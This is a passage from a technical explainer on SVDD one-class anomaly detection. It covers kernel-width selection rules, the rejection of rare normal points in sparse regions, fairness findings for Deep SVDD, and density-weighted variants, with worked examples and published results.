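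In *Peak Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description*, Kakde, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2016) counted the support vectors for a different banana-shaped data set of 267 points, with C set so high that slack had no effect. Dividing their counts by 267 gives the leave-one-out upper limit on the false alarm rate.

| Width s | Support vectors | Limit on false alarms | Outline |
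|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 267 | 100% | Very jagged |
| 0.57 | 86 | 32% | First clear banana |
| 1.56 | 30 | 11% | Smooth banana |
| Above 7.1 | 3 | 1% | Follows only the outer curve |

The widest kernel looks best by this measure, although it accepts everything in the hollow. That is a problem only if unfamiliar inputs appear there, and the 267 normal points contain no information about that.

An engineer can choose the width s for an ordinary classifier by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to part of the labelled data and counting its mistakes on the rest. *Model Selection for Anomaly Detection* (2017) explains that this does not work for one-class models because there are no abnormal data on which to count misses. Any rule for choosing s from normal data alone must therefore assume something about either where outliers lie or what a good boundary looks like.

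### Matching the number of support vectors

Tax and Duin's original rule, from 1999, sets s from the false alarm rate that the user will tolerate. If that rate is 5%, the user adjusts s until 5% of the training points are support vectors. This makes the outline about as tight as the tolerated rate allows, on the assumption that a tighter outline excludes more unfamiliar inputs.

The estimate behind the rule can be quite accurate. In an experiment on images of handwritten threes, Tax and Duin trained SVDD on 400 examples, of which 11% became support vectors. The detector then rejected 24 of 200 new threes, or 12%. One rejected image was a 13 that the software had failed to split into two digits.

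The rule does not determine both s and ν, because many combinations of them give the same share of support vectors but can produce very different boundaries. Tax and Duin therefore added a second criterion, the volume inside the boundary.

### Inventing the outliers

Their 2001 method estimates this volume by scattering artificial outliers evenly in and around the normal data and counting how many the detector accepts. It then chooses s and ν to minimise

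λ × (share of support vectors) + (1 − λ) × (share of artificial outliers accepted).

With λ = ½, the two shares count equally. In most of the authors' tests the exact value of λ made little difference.

The artificial outliers have to lie close to the normal data, or almost none will fall inside the boundary. If the normal data fill a cube and the outliers fill a cube with edges 10% longer, the larger cube has 2.6 times the volume in 10 dimensions, 6.7 times in 20, and about 4 million times in 160. In 160 dimensions, 100,000 artificial outliers would probably all miss the normal data. Tax and Duin hoped that the plain SVDD sphere would fit more tightly than a box. To fill a sphere of radius 1 evenly in d dimensions, one can draw a random direction and set the distance from the centre to u^(1/d), where u is a random number between 0 and 1.

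They tested the method on textures. Each input was a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, and the detector trained on 400 patches of one texture. Patches of a second texture then served as real outliers. After reducing the 256 pixel values to 35 features, they also set the width by hand, with the following results when no slack was allowed:

| Width s | False alarm rate | Real outliers accepted | Artificial outliers accepted |
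|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 2.4% | 46.2% | 6.10% |
| 3.9 | 4.4% | 32.5% | 0.60% |
| 2.6 | 10.6% | 8.2% | 0.01% |
| 2.2 | 15.2% | 1.8% | 0.00% |

Reducing the kernel width from 3.9 to 2.2 removed nearly all the misses but raised the false alarm rate by about 11 percentage points. The reduction in misses barely improved the criterion, because the detector was already rejecting more than 99% of the artificial outliers. The automatic method selected a width of 4.7, at which the detector accepted 40% of the real outliers.

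The automatic method accepted 42% of the real outliers with 160 features, but only 16% with 12 features. With 12 features, it accepted 51% when the artificial outliers were drawn from a box instead of a sphere, which supports using a sphere. Discarding features helped here mainly because it made the volume easier to measure, but it could also remove the features that separate the two textures.

In another pair of textures, the detector accepted 99% of the real outliers while rejecting only 8% of the normal patches. The normal texture consisted of long straws. The outlier texture contained shorter versions of the same straws, and its patches formed a tight cluster inside the normal data. A mixture of Gaussians, which models density, failed just as badly. A narrower kernel would not have helped much, because these outliers lay among the normal patches. Testing with the artificial outliers did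 not reveal this problem.

### Setting the width from typical distances

Several faster rules set s to a fraction of D, the root-mean-square distance between pairs of training points. D is easy to compute because D² is about twice the sum of the feature variances.

Chaudhuri, Kakde and colleagues (2017), in *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection*, derived such a rule from the small-width limit. The kernel matrix is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training points. As s shrinks, it approaches the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and every point becomes a support vector. To avoid this, they required the squares of the off-diagonal entries to add up to at least δ²N, for some small number δ. Replacing the average of these squares with a simpler lower bound gives the mean criterion,

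s = D √(2 / ln((N − 1)/δ²)).

The median criterion uses the median distance in place of D. With either criterion, the user still has to choose δ. The authors set it to √2 × 10⁻⁶ because this worked in most of their tests.

In *A New Bandwidth Selection Criterion for Using SVDD to Analyze Hyperspectral Data*, Liao, Kakde and colleagues (2018) kept the formula but calculated δ from N. They set δ to the value at which the width grows at the same rate as δ, again because good results tended to occur there. They compared this modified mean criterion with the older VAR criterion of Khazai and colleagues, which uses only the variances of the features. Many users accept a software default instead. *H-Alpha Anomalyzer* (2025), a study of anomalies in images of the Sun, mentions two popular defaults, "auto" and "scale". If every feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, both set s to the square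 root of the number of features.

Put in terms of D, with 1,000 training points, the rules differ by a factor of four:

| Rule | Width s |
|---|---|
| Mean criterion | 0.24 D |
| Modified mean criterion | 0.36 D |
| Software default, standardised features | 0.71 D |
| VAR criterion | 1.00 D |

No single fraction suits all data. On two-dimensional data shaped like bananas, stars and clusters, the mean criterion gave good outlines, but it merged two of the four clusters in one data set. A width equal to the median distance, which is usually close to D, did poorly on all these shapes. The curved band of a banana is much narrower than the banana's full extent, so the kernel has to be narrow too.

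The mean criterion also did well on random polygons with 5 to 30 corners. Chaudhuri and colleagues scored each detector by F1, which is 2a/(2a + b + c), where a is the number of normal inputs accepted, b the number of normal inputs rejected, and c the number of unfamiliar inputs accepted. A perfect detector scores 1. The mean and median criteria always reached at least 80% of the best F1 possible at any width, and usually more than 90%.

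With many features, a kernel width set to a small fraction of D can be much too narrow. If nearly all pairs of points are about D apart, a width of 0.36 D makes the similarity between any two of them about 0.0005, close to the k = 0 row of the earlier table. A width of 0.71 D makes it about 0.14. Overly narrow widths probably explain why the modified mean criterion deteriorated quickly in simulations as the number of features rose from 5 to 40.

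Liao and colleagues got better results on real data with many features. Their three data sets were satellite or aerial images with 145 to 200 colour bands per pixel. They fitted one SVDD to each type of land and assigned every pixel to the type whose sphere it matched best. The modified mean criterion labelled 87.6%, 84.6% and 56.2% of the pixels correctly, compared with 80.2%, 83.1% and 53.0% for the mean criterion. But every pixel belonged to a known type, so these figures do not measure how well the detectors would reject unfamiliar types.

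### Watching what changes as the kernel widens

The peak criterion, which Kakde and colleagues proposed in 2016, fits SVDD at many widths and records the optimal value of the dual for each. Without slack, this value equals R². It falls from almost 1 at tiny widths towards 0 at large ones, and the criterion selects the first width at which the second derivative of this curve reaches zero, where the fall is steepest. When all pairs of points are the same distance d apart, R² is proportional to 1 − exp(−d²/s²), and the selected width is s = d√(2/3), or about 0.82 d. This is wider than the mean criterion would choose and closer to the software default.

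There is no proof that the steepest fall marks a good outline. Kakde and colleagues noticed the pattern in two-dimensional data and then tested it more widely. On random polygons, F1 was always more than 90% of the best possible. On Shuttle, a space shuttle data set with nine measurements per example, they trained on 2,000 examples of the most common class. The rule gave widths from 20 to 25, and the best width, judged against the labels, was 24.

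Later tests by overlapping teams gave different results on the same data. Peredriy, Kakde and Chaudhuri (2016), in *Kernel Bandwidth Selection for SVDD*, used a sampling version of the rule on all 45,586 examples of the common class and got a width of about 12.5. They also found that the result depends on how strongly the user smooths the curve before looking for its steepest point. On the banana data, two smoothing settings gave widths of 0.57 and 0.92. The rule is also slow because it fits the model at many widths. Fitting 120 widths to 108,000 readings from a simulated chemical plant took almost 44 minutes. The documentation for SAS's *SVDD Procedure* illustrates the rule on a much smaller set of 582 points in a star shape, with 50 widths.

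The trace criterion chooses a kernel width without fitting SVDD. In *The Trace Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description*, Chaudhuri, Sadek and colleagues (2018) divide the data into a few clusters, usually five, and take their centres as representative points. For each width, they calculate how well combinations of the mapped centres can reproduce the mapped training points. The fit improves from very poor at tiny widths, where every point is dissimilar to every other, to very good at huge widths, where all points look alike. They select the width at which the fit improves fastest, where the kernel begins to pick up the coarse structure of the data.

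In simulations with 5 to 40 features, the normal data filled a ball and the unfamiliar inputs lay in a shell just outside it. The trace and peak criteria kept F1 above 0.9 throughout. When the data filled a cube, F1 stayed above 0.7. On the ball data, the trace criterion took less than a second, while the peak criterion took more than 20 seconds. These tests suit a rule that produces a tight boundary, because the unfamiliar inputs surrounded the normal data on every side.

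### Comparing the rules

Chaudhuri and colleagues also compared six rules on Shuttle and on Tennessee Eastman, a simulated chemical process with 41 features and 20 kinds of fault. Their comparison included three rules from other groups:

- The coefficient of variation rule makes the off-diagonal kernel values vary as much as possible relative to their mean.
- The farthest-neighbour rule maximises the gap between each point's similarity to its nearest neighbour and to its farthest one.
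- Self-adaptive data shifting finds points on the edge of the data, places artificial outliers just beyond them and then uses cross-validation.

| Rule | Shuttle: s | Shuttle: F1 | Tennessee Eastman: s | Tennessee Eastman: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best width according to labels | 24 | 0.96 | 17 | 0.18 |
| Trace | 19 | 0.96 | 16 | 0.18 |
| Modified mean | 24 | 0.96 | 16 | 0.18 |
| Self-adaptive data shifting | 20 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.18 |
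| Coefficient of variation | 13 | 0.93 | 10 | 0.15 |
| Farthest neighbour | 318 | 0.91 | 34 | 0.17 |
| Peak | 7 | 0.81 | 10 | 0.15 |

About 78% of the Shuttle test inputs belong to the normal class, so a detector that accepted every input would have an F1 of about 0.88. The farthest-neighbour rule, with a width of 318, scores only slightly higher, and the peak criterion scores lower. The peak criterion's width of 7 is also far below the 20 to 25 that Kakde and colleagues found with a training sample of the same size. On Tennessee Eastman, F1 is only 0.18 even at the best width, so the choice of width is not the main obstacle there.

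Researchers at SAS, which sells SVDD software, proposed the peak, mean, modified mean and trace criteria and ran most of these comparisons. Trittenbach, Böhm and Assent observed in *Active Learning of SVDD Hyperparameter Values* (2019) that evaluations typically cover only a few rules and little benchmark data, and that papers rarely discuss when a rule works well. They saw no objective criterion for choosing among the rules, since each starts from a different but equally plausible intuition.

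In their own method, LAMA, a person labels a few well-chosen inputs as normal or not. LAMA extends each label to nearby points, then selects the kernel width that best gives high kernel values to pairs with the same label and low values to pairs with different labels. In their experiments it did better than three rules that use no labels, and on several data sets it came close to the best result possible with any setting.

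Recent studies also tend to use labelled examples. *Generalized Reference Kernel With Negative Samples For Support Vector One-class Classification* (2025) assumes that at least a few negative examples are available for training and uses them to choose the parameters by cross-validation. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) tunes detectors of abnormal battery charging cycles on data sets with labelled outliers, then applies the average of the best settings to unlabelled data sets. Hussein and Anwar still list sensitivity to parameters among the persistent problems of SVDD and the one-class SVM. As with known outliers in training, the labels help mainly with faults similar to the labelled ones, so a width that catches worn bearings may be too wide to catch a loose bolt.

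## Why normal points in sparse regions are rejected

All the rules for choosing a kernel width give a single value of s for the whole data set, which causes problems when the normal data are dense in one region and sparse in another. SVDD often rejects rare but legitimate inputs, as density estimates do, although Tax hoped that a boundary method would keep them.

Two separate settings can cause SVDD to reject a normal point in a sparse region: ν, which limits the share of training points left outside the sphere, and s, the width of the Gaussian kernel.

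### Ninety packed points and ten lone ones

Suppose a training set has 100 normal points. Ninety lie so close together, relative to the kernel width s, that the kernel value between any two of them is nearly 1. The other ten lie far from the ninety and from one another, so their kernel values with all other points are nearly 0.

The dual then depends only on the total weight W of the packed group and the weights β₁, ..., β₁₀ of the lone points. SVDD has to minimise

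W² + β₁² + ... + β₁₀², where the weights add up to 1.

The sum of squares is smallest when all eleven terms are equal, so the packed group as a whole and each lone point get a weight of 1/11. A point's kernel score here is the weight of its group. All 100 points therefore score 0.091 and lie on the boundary, and the detector accepts them all.

This solution requires each lone point to have a weight of 1/11, but no point may have a weight above C = 1/(νN). This cap is 1/10 at ν = 0.10, which is high enough, but 1/12 at ν = 0.12, which is too low. The ten lone points then have a total weight of 10/12, and the remaining 2/12 goes to the packed group.

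| ν | Cap C | Score of each lone point | Score of the packed group | Training points rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.091 | 0.091 | None |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.091 | None |
| 0.12 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 | All ten lone points |
| 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.500 | All ten lone points |

At ν = 0.12, the packed points set the threshold because their weights are well below the cap. The lone points have half the score of the packed points and fall outside the boundary. This change occurs at ν = 0.11, where the cap is exactly 1/11.

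The primal objective gives the same answer. A sphere around all 100 points has R² = 0.909. At ν = 0.12, leaving out the lone points reduces R² to 0.764 but adds a slack penalty of 0.139. The total is 0.903, so the objective is now slightly lower with the lone points left out.

One close neighbour can be enough to keep a point from being rejected. If two of the ten lone points lay next to each other, they could carry a weight of 2C between them, and at ν = 0.11 the detector would accept both and reject the other eight. SVDD therefore rejects the most isolated points first, whether or not they are faulty. An engineer might set ν to 0.12, believing that a dozen of the recordings are faulty. If the faulty recordings lie among the densely packed points, the detector will accept them and reject ten good ones.

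The same reasoning applies to any number of tight, widely separated groups. With G groups, each gets a total weight of 1/G if the cap allows. A group of n points can have a total weight of at most nC = n/(νN). SVDD therefore keeps every group if the smallest has at least νN/G points, which is ν times the average group size.

This rule shows when Tax's hope is justified. In the earlier motor example, the training set had 980 recordings at idle and 20 at full load. If each kind forms one tight group, the average group size is 500, and SVDD accepts the full-load recordings if ν is at most 20/500, or 0.04. At ν = 0.03, SVDD accepts all 20, while a density estimate that cuts off the lowest 3% of the training data rejects them all. At ν = 0.05, SVDD also rejects all 20.

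### Gaps between the training points

A detector can accept the training points in a sparse region and still reject new inputs there. At ν = 0.10, each of the ten lone points in the example lies exactly on the boundary, and the score falls as soon as an input moves away from the point, so the detector rejects everything around it.

Lowering ν does not help, because there is a limit on how far from the training data an accepted input can lie. The kernel score is a weighted average of kernel values, so it cannot exceed the kernel value for the nearest training point. No support vector scores above the threshold, so the threshold is at least the average of the support vectors' scores, weighted by αᵢ. This average equals ΣΣαᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), which is at least Σαᵢ², and this is at least 1/N because the weights add up to 1. The threshold is therefore at least 1/N for any ν, and an input is rejected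 if its kernel value for the nearest training point is below 1/N.

With 100 training points, the detector therefore rejects any input whose kernel value with its nearest training point is below 0.01, which means any input more than 2.15 s from that point, whatever the value of ν. Such inputs are rare in dense regions, but most normal inputs in a sparse region may be that far from their nearest training point.

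As with the motor at full load, the overall false alarm rate can be low even when the method rejects many normal points in the sparse region, if few test inputs come from there. More data would narrow the gaps between normal points in that region, but if only one recording in ten comes from it, getting 100 new recordings there would require making about 1,000 in total.

The other remedy is a wider kernel, but this also loosens the boundary around the dense region. Suppose the dense region consists of two tightly packed groups of recordings, 1 unit apart, and only faults occur between them. Far away, the sparse region contains two single recordings, 4 units apart, and normal inputs also occur between them. A good detector would reject the middle of the first gap and accept the middle of the second.

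Without slack, the two sides of a gap of length d have equal weights. If k = exp(−d²/s²) is the kernel value between them, the score in the middle of the gap, divided by the threshold, is

2k^(1/4) / (1 + k).

The detector accepts the middle if this ratio is at least 1, which happens when s is at least about 0.64 d.

| Width s | Ratio in the dense region's gap (should be below 1) | Ratio in the sparse region's gap (should be at least 1) |
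|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.0000002 |
| 1.5 | 1.09 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

The detector rejects the faults only if the width is below 0.64 and accepts the normal inputs only if it is above 2.56, so no single width does both. At a width of 1.5, it accepts the faults and rejects the normal inputs. If the data have two features, the boundary also bulges sideways. At s = 3, the detector accepts inputs up to 0.49 units to either side of the line joining the two dense groups, so its outline there is almost a full circle. The next section describes modified methods that adapt to the local density.

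### A density contour with the top cut off

Theory supports the view that SVDD with a narrow kernel finds a density contour. In *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, Vert and Vert (2006) studied the one-class SVM as the number of training points grows and the kernel width shrinks towards zero. Their result also applies to SVDD, because the two methods are equivalent with a Gaussian kernel.

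They wrote the method as a search for the function f that minimises

(1/N) Σ max(1 − f(xᵢ), 0) + λ‖f‖².

The first term penalises training points that score below 1, and the second penalises complicated functions. The constant λ has the same role as ν and stays fixed as N grows. Vert and Vert proved that f approaches

- p(x)/(2λ) wherever the density p(x) of the normal data is at most 2λ, and
- 1 wherever the density is higher.

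The limit is the density capped at 2λ. Setting a threshold on f below 1 therefore gives a level set of the density, which by definition excludes low-density regions, even if the inputs there are normal.

People also describe SVDD as insensitive to density because all regions above the cut get the same score, even if one is sampled a thousand times as heavily as another. Below the cut, the score is proportional to the density, as in a density estimate.

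The example of 90 and 10 points shows the same pattern. The packed group holds 0.90 of the data, and each lone point holds 0.01. These shares can be drawn as eleven bars, with the tallest cut down until the bars add up to ν. At ν = 0.12, the packed group's bar is cut to 0.02, and the lone points' bars remain at 0.01. This two-to-one ratio matches the scores of 0.167 and 0.083. At ν = 0.11 or less, the cut is at or below the lone points' height, so all the bars are equal and the detector keeps every group.

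The theorem covers only thresholds strictly below 1, while the one-class SVM normally uses a threshold of exactly 1, at the edge of the flat top. It also requires the kernel width to shrink at a suitable rate, and the convergence it guarantees is slow. For a fairly smooth density, halving the error bound takes about 32 times as much data with two features and about 4 billion times as much with 20. An engineer with a few hundred recordings and a wide kernel is far from the limit the theorem describes, and may get a boundary closer to a plain sphere.

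Whether rejecting normal points in sparse regions is a fault depends on the detector's aim. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, in *Density Level Detection is Classification*, describe anomalies as points that are "not concentrated", which they call one of the most common definitions. Under this definition, an isolated normal recording is an anomaly, so a detector is correct to reject it.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, found that nearly all earlier work aimed to reject low-density regions, but that SVDD does not explicitly solve this problem. SVDD controls the false alarm rate but does not guarantee the smallest region with that rate. It can therefore reject rare normal inputs and still not have the tightest possible boundary.

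A different goal is to estimate the support, the smallest closed region that contains normal data with probability 1. Sparse parts of the support then count as much as dense ones. The simplest estimator, due to Devroye and Wise, draws a ball of the same size around every training point and accepts anything inside a ball. Each lone point in the example would get as large a ball as the packed points, but so would any faulty recording in the training set. The method therefore lacks the protection that slack provides.

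*Regularized Kernel Algorithms for Support Estimation* proves that a method based on kernel principal component analysis finds the true support as data accumulate, if the kernel meets a condition called separating. The kernel exp(−γ‖x − y‖) meets it, but the Gaussian kernel does not. Functions built from Gaussian kernels are so smooth that if one equals zero throughout a small region, it equals zero everywhere, so they cannot mark out a solid region exactly. The paper reports that the Gaussian kernel still gave reasonable estimates in practice.

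### The water pump

Tax tested his hope for boundary methods on a small submersible water pump. He could run it at five speeds and three loads, giving 15 normal operating conditions, and could simulate three faults: a loose foundation, an imbalance and a failed bearing. He used three of the five vibration sensors, leaving out the noisiest measurements, and turned each recording into a spectrum of 64 features, which measure the vibration's strength at different frequencies.

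He then trained detectors on five sets of normal recordings, four of which left out some of the speeds or loads. Every test set covered all the speeds and loads, and contained 213 to 234 normal recordings and 666 to 687 faulty ones. A detector trained on one of the four incomplete sets could do well only by accepting normal recordings from operating conditions missing from its training set.

Tax compared SVDD with a single-Gaussian density estimate, a Parzen density estimate and a nearest-neighbour method. The nearest-neighbour method divides the distance from a new input to its nearest training point by the distance from that training point to its own nearest neighbour, so it accepts more distant inputs where the training points are farther apart.

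| Set | Speeds (Hz) | Loads (kW) | Training recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46, 48, 50, 52, 54 | 2.5, 2.9, 3.3 | 216 | Nearest neighbour best, SVDD good |
| 2 | 46, 50, 54 | 2.9, 3.3 | 83 | SVDD clearly best |
| 3 | 46, 54 | 2.5, 3.3 | 64 | SVDD clearly best |
| 4 | 50 | 2.5, 2.9, 3.3 | 41 | All poor, SVDD slightly ahead |
| 5 | 46, 48, 50, 52, 54 | 2.9 | 78 | Nearest neighbour best, SVDD relatively poor |

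The results for sets 2 and 3 are the best evidence for Tax's view. On set 2, the single Gaussian accepted every input, faulty or not. The Parzen estimator and the nearest-neighbour method rejected about half of the normal test recordings, even with their thresholds set to accept all the training data, because they could not cover conditions between those recorded. SVDD still performed well on set 3, which contained only the four combinations of extreme speed and load. Tax concluded that recordings of the extremes were enough for SVDD to describe the whole normal range.

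Set 4 had recordings at only one speed, and the missing speeds were both higher and lower, so the training data included neither extreme. Tax also reduced the 64 features to five for this set because it had only 41 recordings. Set 5 had all the speeds but only one load, and the detectors did much better, which suggests that speed affects the vibrations more than load does. SVDD still did worse than the nearest-neighbour method. Tax attributed this to the small sample, and a plot of the data showed three small clusters with only a few training recordings each. A single width could easily leave gaps in clusters like these.

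The experiment used one pump, and the number of recordings varied along with the operating conditions. Set 4 had both the narrowest range of speeds and the fewest recordings, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the poor results. SVDD's success on sets 2 and 3 involved conditions that were missing altogether, many of them between recorded ones. It does not show that SVDD keeps a rare condition inside the boundary when ν is high enough to let it be excluded.

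In one artificial test, the training points were drawn unevenly from the full normal range. They followed a triangular distribution, while the normal test points were spread evenly over the same range, a square or its equivalent in 5 or 10 dimensions. With 100 training points, SVDD and the self-organising map (which fits a grid of prototypes to the data) did best, and the Parzen estimator did worse than even simple clustering methods. With only 10 training points, the Parzen estimator was among the more reliable methods.

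SVDD lost its advantage when the training and test data had the same distribution. The Parzen estimator then gave acceptable results on nearly every artificial data set, and SVDD approached its performance only when the sample was large. SVDD is therefore most useful when the engineer knows the limits of normal operation but not how often each condition will occur.

### Who gets flagged

When the inputs describe people, a sparse region may correspond to a minority group. Zhang and Davidson (2020) tested this in *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection* using Deep SVDD, which replaces the kernel with a neural network trained to map normal data close to a fixed centre. They used celebrity photographs labelled "attractive" or "plain" and trained the detector only on the attractive faces. The labels are subjective, but they let Zhang and Davidson compare how often the detector flagged men and women.

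The training set had 16,000 women's faces and 4,000 men's. The test set had equal numbers of men and women among both the attractive and the plain faces. Deep SVDD flagged 1,146 men and 854 women. The ratio of the two flag rates is 0.75, which fails the "80% rule" used by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which requires at least 0.80.

Balancing group sizes in training does not always remove the disparity, so scarcity cannot be the only cause. Discarding 12,000 faces from the larger group brought the ratio above 0.80. In another experiment, however, the normal training data were handwritten threes, half of them in inverted colours, and the detector still flagged 1,041 test images of one kind and 743 of the other. In a third, which mixed digits from two sources, balancing the training set made the disparity worse. Zhang and Davidson got more even results by training the network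 to learn features that hide group membership. On the faces, this changed the counts to 1,020 and 980, but the method requires a group label for every training example.

Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, looked at many more groups. They ran Deep SVDD and an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and flags those it reconstructs badly, on 63,233 photographs labeled with 111 attributes. For each of the 222 combinations of attribute and detector, they compared the flag rates for people with the attribute and for everyone else, dividing the higher rate by the lower. The ratio was below 1.2 in more than 70% of cases, so most disparities were small.

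Deep SVDD was less fair than the autoencoder overall. Livanos and Davidson attribute this to its single centre, which allows for only one kind of normal example. Which groups were affected depended on the detector and the data. Among the celebrity photographs, the ratio for grey hair was 2.4 with Deep SVDD and 1.05 with the autoencoder, while for beards it was 1.3 with Deep SVDD and 3.2 with the autoencoder. Fewer than 2% of groups, including people wearing hats, had poor results in every case.

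Disparities tended to be larger for attributes that divided the data unevenly. They also correlated with how hard the group's images were to compress, how much irrelevant details such as backgrounds varied, and how unreliable the group's labels were. Correlations like these cannot isolate the effect of rarity.

Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, simulated two groups of 1,000 people with the same share of true outliers, then changed one property of one group at a time. In one test they removed members of the group at random, in steps from 1% to 80%. In others they removed only its outliers, made its measurements noisier, or disguised some of its members as belonging to the other group. All four detectors they tested became unfair under some of these changes, but the changes that affected them most differed between detectors.

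A study of four detectors concluded that biased data collection is not the only source of unfairness. Even when the data are accurate, a detector with the wrong assumptions about density will flag members of a group too often if the group is naturally smaller or more varied. SVDD was not among the four detectors, but its single kernel width is an assumption of this kind.

Classifiers have a similar problem with rare classes. Feng and Ge (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, studied training sets in which a few "head" classes have many examples and the "tail" classes have few. They report that detection suffers significantly because models confuse unfamiliar inputs with both head and tail classes. *MARVEL* (2026), a paper on medical images, argues that existing methods often confuse a shortage of data with novelty, so examples of rare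 classes resemble unfamiliar inputs.

Both papers propose methods that use class labels, which at least identify the rare classes. SVDD trains on examples without such labels, so it cannot distinguish five images of a rare but acceptable condition from five spoilt scans.

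## Modified versions for data of uneven density

Researchers have modified SVDD for uneven density in two opposite ways. Density-weighting methods treat an isolated training point as a probable error and move the sphere towards dense regions. Multi-sphere methods, and methods that vary the kernel width, allow that the point may belong to a small normal group.

### Giving dense regions more influence

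Density-induced SVDD was the earliest weighting method covered here. In *Improving support vector data description using local density degree*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2005) gave each training point a number reflecting how crowded its surroundings are, and built this number into the distance between the point and the centre. They reported a more accurate description than plain SVDD on every data set they tried. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2007) applied the method to predicting where in a cell a protein is found, in *Density-Induced Support Vector Data Description*. In *A Modified Approach to Density-Induced Support Vector Data Description*, Park and Kang (2007) described the method as based on the idea that data in denser regions are more significant.

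Phaladiganon, Kim and Chen (2014), in *A Density-focused Support Vector Data Description Method*, stated more explicitly that points in low-density regions are more likely to be novel because they are far from their neighbours. Their method adds a density-based distance to SVDD's usual kernel distance. In their simulations, it had a higher AUROC than plain SVDD.

In *Density weighted support vector data description*, Cha, Kim and Baek (2014) made a different criticism, that SVDD can leave out points from dense regions. This happened in the example of the points 0, 1, 2 and 10, where the stray point at 10 pulled the centre away from 0.

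Density-weighted SVDD gives each point a weight based on the distance dᵢ to its kth nearest neighbour. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Support Vector Data Description with Truncated Loss Function for Outliers Depression*, write it as

wᵢ = 1 − dᵢ / max(d₁, ..., d_N).

The method then minimises R² + C Σwᵢξᵢ under the usual constraints. In the dual, only the upper bound on αᵢ changes, from C to wᵢC.

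With k = 1, the nearest neighbour is 1 unit away for the points 0, 1 and 2 and 8 units away for the point 10, so the weights are 0.875 for the first three points and 0 for the last. At C = 1, the detector accepts everything from 0 to 2 and rejects 10, which the plain sphere could not do at any C. The formula always gives the most isolated point a weight of zero, so leaving that point outside adds no penalty. This helps if 10 is a faulty reading, but wrongly excludes it if it is a rare normal one.

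### Ninety packed points and ten lone ones, with weights

The example of 90 packed points and ten lone ones shows how much the weights can change. Suppose the kernel width is 1 and k is 5. The fifth-nearest neighbour is almost 0 units away for the packed points, 8 units away for nine of the lone points and 10 units away for the tenth. The weights are then almost 1 for the packed points, 0.2 for the nine lone points and 0 for the tenth.

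The tenth lone point has a cap of zero, so it gets a kernel score of 0 and the detector rejects it at any ν. To keep the other nine, SVDD has to give each of them a weight αᵢ of 1/10 and divide the remaining 1/10 among the points in the packed group. The cap for each of the nine is 0.2C = 0.2/(100ν), which is at least 1/10 only if ν is at most 0.02. Plain SVDD kept all ten lone points up to ν = 0.11.

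At ν = 0.05, the nine lone points have a score of 0.04 each and the packed points have a score of 0.64. The detector rejects all ten lone points, or 10% of the training data, although an engineer who chose ν = 0.05 would expect it to reject at most 5%. With weights, ν limits the sum of wᵢ over the points outside the sphere rather than the number of those points. Here the sum is only 1.8, and the limit is νN = 5.

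Other weighting formulas give very different results on the same data. Chen and colleagues also describe a method that divides each point's local density by the highest density in the data. A lone point then has a weight of about 1/90, and the detector keeps the ten only if ν is at most about 0.001. Shi, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Detection Using Improved Support Vector Data Description in Wireless Sensor Networks*, used a gentler formula,

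wᵢ = exp(ω × density at point i / mean density), with ω between 0 and 1.

This weight is always at least 1. It raises the caps of the packed points, which were already high enough, and hardly changes the caps of the lone points, so the limit on ν stays at about 0.11.

### How density weighting performs in tests

Shi and colleagues compared the nearest-neighbour weights with their own exponential weights. They used temperature readings from two sensor stations on a mountain pass and water measurements from a fish farm.

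| Data | Error rate | Plain SVDD | Nearest-neighbour weights | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station 12 | False alarms | 2.0% | 29.5% | 1.6% |
| | Misses | 0% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Station 17 | False alarms | 0.7% | 9.6% | 1.2% |
| | Misses | 1.5% | 36.3% | 0% |
| Fish farm | False alarms | 32.6% | 29.1% | 10.9% |
| | Misses | 3.7% | 7.4% | 0% |

The nearest-neighbour weights increased both kinds of error at the two stations. But on the fish-farm data both formulas reduced false alarms, and the exponential weights cut them by two thirds, so density weighting does not always increase the overall false alarm rate. These averages do not show whether the rejected normal readings came from rare conditions.

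Nearest-neighbour weights also did poorly in a broader comparison. In *ℓp Slack Norm Support Vector Data Description*, Rahimzadeh Arashloo (2022) compared nine detectors on 20 data sets, training them only on normal examples. Density-weighted SVDD had a higher AUROC than plain SVDD on six data sets, a lower one on ten and the same on four. On the Wisconsin data set, its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, against 0.93 for plain SVDD. A variant that combines local and global densities did better, with an average rank of 3.65 among the nine detectors, against 5.20 for plain SVDD and 5.72 for density-weighted SVDD.

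Chen and colleagues compared density-weighted SVDD with plain SVDD on training data containing outliers, where weighting should help most. They mislabelled outliers as normal and added them to the training data of eight data sets, at five levels of contamination each. They scored the detectors by the G-mean, which combines the share of normal inputs accepted with the share of unfamiliar ones rejected. Density-weighted SVDD scored higher than plain SVDD in 19 of the 40 cases, lower in 20 and the same in one.

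An artificial data set suggests why density-weighted SVDD did no better. Chen and colleagues mixed 300 normal points with 20 scattered noise points and 20 clustered ones. Plain SVDD rejected only seven of the 40 noise points. Density-weighted SVDD rejected 22. The 18 it accepted were all clustered, because points in a cluster have close neighbours and therefore high weights.

Their own remedy caps the penalty on slack at a fixed level, so a very remote point incurs no larger penalty than a moderately remote one. All three versions found every noise point in this data set. On a banana-shaped set with 30 clustered and 10 scattered noise points, they found 35 to 38 of the 40, but also rejected 13 to 16 of the 300 normal points.

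### A separate sphere for each group

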